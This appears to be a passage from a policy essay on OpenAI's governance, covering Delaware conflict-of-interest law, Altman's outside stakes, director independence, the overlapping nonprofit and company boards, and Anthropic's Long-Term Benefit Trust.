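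The Delaware General Assembly rewrote the section in March 2025 with *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025). If a deal meets any one of three conditions, a court now can't undo it or award damages against a director or officer because of the conflict. The usual condition is approval by a majority of the disinterested directors, who must know the important facts and act in good faith and without gross negligence. A disinterested director is not a party to the deal and has no interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity about it. The other two conditions are an informed vote of disinterested shareholders and proof that the deal is fair to the company and its shareholders.

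The protection applies even if the interested person started the deal, negotiated it and took part in the meeting that approved it, as long as the directors knew about that involvement. Altman's version of recusal therefore goes further than the statute does. Courts had expected a special committee to be in place before anyone discussed economic terms, but the 2025 changes let the board form one at any point (Jenkins, *DExit*, 2025). Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the protections in February 2026 (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor*, 2026).

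The act still lets companies bind themselves more tightly. Its protections do not stop anyone from asking a court to block a deal that breaks the company's own charter or bylaws. If OpenAI wrote a strict recusal rule into its bylaws, a court could enforce it, whereas a rule found only in an internal policy would be much easier to ignore.

Charities also face federal tax rules on the price of deals with insiders. Section 4958 of the US tax code penalises an "excess benefit", which arises when an insider gets more from a public charity than the charity gets in return. Suppose a charity pays a director $5 million for a building worth $3 million. The director must repay the extra $2 million with interest and owes a tax of 25% of that excess, or $500,000. If he does not repay in time, he owes a further 200% of the excess. Managers who knowingly approved the deal can owe tax too. The charity can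 gain a presumption that the price was fair if people without a conflict approve the deal in advance, rely on data about comparable deals and record their reasons at the time.

This rule probably would not have covered the Helion proposal. A company counts as an insider only if insiders and their families hold more than 35% of its voting power. Altman's one-third stake falls just short, though Brockman's holding might have made up the difference. The investor would also probably have been the for-profit company, and it is unclear whether the rule applies to a business in which the charity owns a minority of the shares but appoints the directors.

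Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, face a stricter rule. The tax code penalises most deals between them and their insiders even at a fair price, because Congress did not want to rely on anyone's judgement of fairness. OpenAI's nonprofit has filed its tax returns as a public charity, so the milder rule applies to it.

### Stronger remedies

The easiest improvement is to start recusal when a deal is first proposed. An executive who thinks OpenAI should look at a company he owns part of would send a short note to a committee of disinterested directors, state his interest, and do nothing more unless the committee asked him a question. The committee would choose who studies the idea, and those people would report to it on that project. They would still know whose idea it was and still work for him afterwards, but they could tell the committee if they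 thought the technology didn't work.

For large deals the committee could also appoint an independent negotiator and pay for an outside valuation. Under Delaware law, when a controlling shareholder makes a deal with a company, one route to legal protection is a committee with the power to negotiate the deal and to reject it. OpenAI could adopt the same procedure for its executives. It would have been useful for Helion, where the price mattered so much, but it could not have helped with SoftBank.

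Divestment, or selling the stake, ends the conflict. Altman has since sold his Reddit shares, though too late for the 2024 deal. A third of a private fusion company is much harder to sell. Few buyers could afford it, and they might ask why the person who knew Helion best wanted to sell. The tax bill would also be large, and company executives, unlike federal officials, cannot postpone capital gains tax when they sell assets to avoid a conflict.

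Putting Altman's Helion stake in a blind trust instead of selling it would do almost nothing to remove the conflict. In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages the owner's assets without telling him what the trust holds. This works for listed shares, which the trustee can quietly replace, but Altman would know that the trust held his Helion stake until he read in the news that it had been sold. If he can't sell, OpenAI could refuse to do business with Helion for as long as he owns a large part of it. OpenAI would lose a supplier that might one day be important, but Helion has no electricity to sell yet.

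A ban on outside stakes would prevent such problems. Boards of public companies typically restrict the outside investments of top executives, as Business Today notes. Mathews reported that in 2023 Altman described a looser approach, in which an executive should tell the board about all his investments but avoid only those that are "directly an issue" for his own company. That may be enough for the head of a restaurant chain, but an AI lab buys power, chips, data and payment services, and sells to almost every industry, so nearly any startup can become "directly an issue".

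Good candidates often arrive with investments, and a lab that made them sell everything would lose some of them. A ban on *new* stakes mostly avoids this problem, and it would have made a large difference at OpenAI. Altman first invested in Helion years before he became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019, but he put in $375 million in 2021. The ban could exempt broad index funds, but it would have to cover family investment firms, or it would miss stakes like the one in Stoke.

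### Paying the chief executive in equity

Executives who accept such a ban usually get shares in their own company in exchange. Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, and his salary in 2024 was $66,000. Nearly all his wealth therefore depends on other companies, some of which deal with OpenAI.

Equity makes a ban on outside stakes easier to accept, but it does not replace the ban, and it would not have fixed the Helion conflict on its own. If Altman had owned 1% of OpenAI, his stake would have been worth $8.5 billion at the $850 billion valuation reported in April 2026. If OpenAI had then lost its entire $500 million in Helion, his share of the loss would have been $5 million, against a possible paper gain of about $10 billion.

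Giving the chief executive shares also creates a conflict, since it would give them a personal reason to put profit before the mission. If OpenAI delayed a model because of a safety problem and its valuation fell by 5%, a 1% holding would lose $425 million. OpenAI already accepts this risk with Brockman, but the chief executive has more say over when a model comes out. A cash salary would avoid the problem, but it would have to be enormous to matter to someone with billions in startups.

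*Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that Altman, in a Vanity Fair interview published in October 2026, called his lack of equity a mistake and a "big trust-destroying thing" because most people don't think about the world that way. He is probably right that people find it odd that he runs a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars for almost no pay, and it leads them to look for his reward elsewhere. But in the same interview he promised that the mission would come first even if OpenAI's share price "falls a lot" after a listing, and that promise is easier to believe from someone who owns almost none of the shares.

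## Independent directors and nonprofit control

When Altman recuses himself, the remaining directors make the decision. Recusal therefore works only if they have no interest of their own in the deal or in pleasing him. Companies call such directors independent but test independence in different ways, and OpenAI's directors do much better on the lenient test than on the strict one.

### Two tests of independence

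A lenient test of a director's independence is whether the director owns equity in the lab. For years OpenAI applied this test to its board, saying that most directors were independent and that independent directors held no equity in OpenAI. A stricter test is whether the director has a material tie to the lab, its managers, its suppliers or its rivals. The tie can be a job, a contract, an investment or a family relationship, and it is material if it could affect a reasonable person's judgement.

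Altman comes close to passing the equity test for independence, even though he is the chief executive whom independent directors are supposed to oversee. His only reported stake in OpenAI was a small indirect one through a Y Combinator fund.

Adam D'Angelo and Bret Taylor are harder cases. D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs Poe, an app that gives subscribers access to chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors. Quora is therefore both a customer of OpenAI and a competitor of ChatGPT. Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, co-founded Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents to businesses. OpenAI's prices and product plans can affect each man's wealth even if he owns no OpenAI shares. Either could easily recuse himself from decisions about a contract between OpenAI and his own company. Recusal is less practical when the board discusses which products to build next, because Taylor would miss much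 of the discussion if he left whenever AI agents came up.

While Shivon Zilis was an OpenAI director, she was also an executive at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, and had children with him. An equity test would miss her ties to Musk. The New York Stock Exchange's family rules might miss them too, since they cover spouses, close relatives and people who share a home, but not necessarily two parents who live apart. She left OpenAI's board in 2023, the year Musk founded a competing lab, xAI.

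Some directors dealt with a conflict by leaving. Local News Matters reported that Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that Musk told staff in 2018 he was leaving because Tesla planned to speed up its AI work and would compete for the same engineers. Holden Karnofsky left in 2021, when his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. Reid Hoffman left in March 2023 because his venture firm was investing in companies that build on OpenAI's models.

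Resignation is the cleanest remedy for a director's conflict, but it can leave a board with too few members. OpenAI had nine directors at the start of 2023. Hoffman, Zilis and Will Hurd, who ran for president, left that year, and OpenAI had not replaced any of them by November, when four of the remaining six directors dismissed Altman.

A strict test also needs a threshold, or buying a ChatGPT subscription would disqualify someone. Under the New York Stock Exchange's rules, a director is not independent if they work for another company whose payments to or from the listed company exceed $1 million or 2% of the other company's revenue, whichever is greater. A bank with $20 billion in revenue could pay OpenAI $400 million a year, and the bank's chief executive would still pass that test as an OpenAI director. For a startup with $200 million in revenue, the limit would be $4 million. The rule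 sensibly measures how much the director's company depends on the relationship, but it is a poor measure of how much OpenAI wants to keep a large customer happy.

### The board since 2024

In March 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that Altman was rejoining the board along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Simo became an OpenAI executive in 2025 and is no longer a director.

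There is no sign that the prospect of a job at OpenAI affected Simo's decisions on the board. But a director who might want a senior job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever makes the appointment. OpenAI could require directors to wait a year after leaving the board before taking such a job, though it would lose some good recruits.

Larry Summers, the former Treasury secretary, resigned from OpenAI's board in November 2025 after lawmakers released his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein (Bloomberg's *Larry Summers Steps Down From OpenAI Board Over Epstein Ties* (2025)). The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, now has eleven directors.

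| Foundation director | Joined | Also on the company's board? | Other role, past or present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | 2023 | Yes | Co-founder of Sierra |
| Sam Altman | Rejoined 2024 | Yes | OpenAI's chief executive |
| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | Yes | Chief executive of Quora |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | 2024 | Yes | Former head of the Gates Foundation |
| Nicole Seligman | 2024 | Yes | Former general counsel of Sony |
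| Paul Nakasone | 2024 | Yes | Former head of the National Security Agency |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | 2025 | Yes | Head of Global Infrastructure Partners, part of BlackRock |
| David Vélez | 2026 | Yes | Founder and head of Nubank |
| Robin Vince | 2026 | Yes | Head of BNY |
| Zico Kolter | 2024 | No, observer | Professor at Carnegie Mellon |
| Paul Christiano | 2026 | No, observer | Government AI adviser |

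Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) interpreted the appointments as preparation for a public share sale. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that both men's banks are prominent OpenAI customers, profiled on its website. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement did not mention this or promise any recusal. A bank that buys software has a fairly mild conflict, mostly over price and service, and a sentence of disclosure would have dealt with much of it. Ogunlesi's position may matter more because his firm invests in energy and data centres, which OpenAI needs in enormous quantities.

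Christiano, who was appointed in September, is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation said that in that role he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. The recusal is broad, and the government loses one of its best-qualified evaluators as a result. Christiano also led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. It is unclear from the announcement whether he kept any equity from those years, which is the first thing to check under the easy test.

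### One set of directors for two organisations

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all of the company's directors. It received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also make up the company's entire board. The people who are supposed to oversee the company on the mission's behalf are therefore mostly overseeing themselves. As Foundation directors they have a duty to the mission, but as company directors they may also weigh investors' interests. These duties can conflict even if a director has no outside investments.

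The Foundation also has a large financial interest in the company it supervises. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. If the company delayed a model for safety reasons and its value fell by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion on paper, ten times the minimum it planned in March to spend over the following year. The money would go to charity rather than to any director, so the temptation is weaker than the one Brockman's stake creates, but people who run charities still want them to be well funded.

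The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, Not For Private Gain (2025) worried that this would reward speed when the public needed caution. Tenfold growth over 15 years is about 17% a year, so delaying one model by a few months should rarely decide whether the shares reach the threshold. The bigger problem seems to be that the threshold rewards risk-taking by an organisation meant to guard against catastrophe. The warrant pays nothing if the shares rise ninefold, and its value grows as they rise further above tenfold. Anyone considering only the warrant would therefore prefer an even chance of twentyfold growth or total failure to a certain ninefold gain.

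### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have challenged the restructuring. Both agreed not to object if OpenAI met the conditions set out in an agreement it signed with the California Attorney General (2025) and in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

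The most important condition is that on safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the financial interests of shareholders. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, currently Kolter, cannot be a company director but may attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

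Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more data. But *Not For Private Gain* found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time, and two of them, D'Angelo and Nakasone, also sit on the company's board.

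OpenAI has not published how it defines "safety and security". The term presumably covers decisions about whether to release a dangerous model, but probably not buying electricity from Helion or paying Reddit for data. The mission-only rule would therefore not help with most of Altman's conflicts.

For those, the agreement relies on more ordinary protections. Most of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. The company must also have conflict-of-interest policies, and only independent directors may sit on the audit, pay and nominations committees. This definition of independence is close to the strict test, but the company's own board decides who meets it. In effect, Taylor's fellow directors decide whether Sierra compromises his judgement, and he helps make the same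 decision about them and their businesses.

The condition could still matter after a listing. Stock exchanges normally require a majority of independent directors but exempt companies in which one shareholder controls the election of the board. OpenAI would probably qualify for that exemption because of the Foundation's appointment rights, but the agreement with California contains no such exemption.

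Both states also wanted a second Foundation director within a year who, like Kolter, does not sit on the company's board. Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's condition. California's wording differs slightly, requiring "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" to serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI had said that a second director would "transition" to that position, which suggests that someone would give up a company seat. Instead it added a new director, Christiano. California could reasonably accept this, since Christiano may well be a better check than a director who had just left the company's board. However, the addition of Vélez and Vince raised the number of directors on both boards, who have two sets of duties, from seven to nine.

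Those directors must take yearly training on what they owe to each board. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it, so a company employee helps teach the Foundation's directors about their obligations to the Foundation.

### The experts in Musk's lawsuit

Musk's lawsuit could have produced a ruling on whether OpenAI's nonprofit had been loyal to its mission. His lawyers called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofit custom. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer said OpenAI had departed from custom in several areas, assuming Musk's lawyers could prove the facts they gave him. He said a board should not tolerate a chief executive who gives it incomplete or unreliable information. He also said the nonprofit had given up significant value in Microsoft's $10 billion investment of 2023 and in the 2025 restructuring without properly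 evaluating what it got in return.

A defence lawyer asked Schizer whether OpenAI, with a stake worth about $200 billion, lacked the money to pursue any part of its mission. Schizer replied that a board that had done its job could have had more. As a matter of conflict rules, his argument is stronger, because a charity that sells a $3 million building for $2 million has made a bad deal even if it is still rich.

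OpenAI called as a witness Daniel Hemel, a tax law professor at New York University, who had found that 92% of the 100 largest US charities had for-profit subsidiaries. Some subsidiaries were larger than their parents, as with the trust that runs a Pennsylvania school and owns the Hershey chocolate company. In most of the cases he examined, the charity had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit has. John Coates of Harvard Law School testified that Schizer was repeatedly wrong and had no quantitative analysis to support some of his opinions on the Microsoft deals.

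The two sides were partly answering different questions. Hemel's figures are good evidence that a charity can own a big business without doing anything unusual, but they don't show that the same people should run both or that the charity got a fair price. Coates's criticism is about the price, and it is serious because it is hard to say that a board gave away too much without estimating how much. The comparison with Hershey is also limited, because the school's trustees want the chocolate company to do well and rarely have a reason to stop it selling chocolate, whereas OpenAI's Foundation may have to stop its company from selling its main product.

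On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) explains that the claims had a three-year time limit. The jury did not rule on their merits. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, accepted it and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

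OpenAI won completely, but the verdict did not decide whether Altman's investments, the overlapping boards or the Microsoft deals were proper. It also does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties and can still go to court if OpenAI breaks their conditions.

### Should the boards be separate?

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). Kolter's later testimony about delayed models is some evidence against this. Not For Private Gain, whose authors include lawyers and a former OpenAI employee, argues more carefully that the power to appoint and dismiss the company's directors would mean a lot if the people holding it were loyal only to the mission, but means very little if they would have to dismiss themselves. The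 group doubts that even conscientious people can keep two loyalties apart at every meeting, and says the Foundation's board should act if it finds that its members can't.

OpenAI says its Foundation and company boards overlap "to avoid fragmented governance". This reason has some merit. The 2023 board had several directors with no commercial stake in OpenAI, and it learned about ChatGPT from Twitter and about the Startup Fund by accident. Tasha McCauley testified that the structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed. Directors who also sit on the company's board routinely see its budgets and contracts and can act on them, whereas a Foundation board made up entirely of outsiders could be fully independent but uninformed.

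The conditions already provide a way for Foundation directors to get information without a seat on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano attend its meetings as non-voting observers. If that is enough for the two people with the most responsibility for safety, it should be enough for the other Foundation directors. OpenAI could still keep some overlap. If four of the nine shared directors gave up their company seats, a majority of the Foundation's board, six of eleven, would serve only the Foundation.

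Strict rules would also exclude people who know the industry. Someone who understands the market for AI agents has quite likely started a company in it, as Taylor did. His commercial experience is a good reason to have him on the company's board, where it is most useful, but a weaker reason to have him chair the Foundation too. Some experts, such as Christiano, have no AI business to run. In his first week as a director, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

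Separate boards would not reduce the Foundation's $200 billion interest. The Foundation could reduce it by selling shares, and would keep its right to appoint directors, which comes from a special class of stock. But selling would make it easier for investors to remove a director who they think gives the mission too much weight. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months with a two-thirds vote. With the holdings of October 2025, and one vote per share, outvoting the Foundation would take Microsoft and about 85% of the shares held by everyone else.

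### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by giving power over its board to people with no financial stake in the company. In 2023 it said its Long-Term Benefit Trust would have five such trustees and the right to elect a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority. The trustees choose their own successors. Unlike OpenAI's Foundation, the trust has no wealth tied to the company's share price, and its membership does not largely overlap with the company's board.

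The trustees held no equity but still faced other conflicts of interest. Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND, stepped down within months to avoid a conflict with RAND's policy work. Christiano, also one of the first trustees, left in 2024 to join the government's AI testing body.

The 2023 terms also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's founders now control 50.1% of the votes on general matters through their special share. If the old clause survived the listing unchanged, outside investors could not use it without the founders. The founders and enough investors together could still override the trustees, who are meant to be independent of both groups.

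The trust's main power also works more slowly than that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. If trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could choose different directors and hope they agreed. Kolter's committee can stop the release directly, provided someone tells it about the danger in time.
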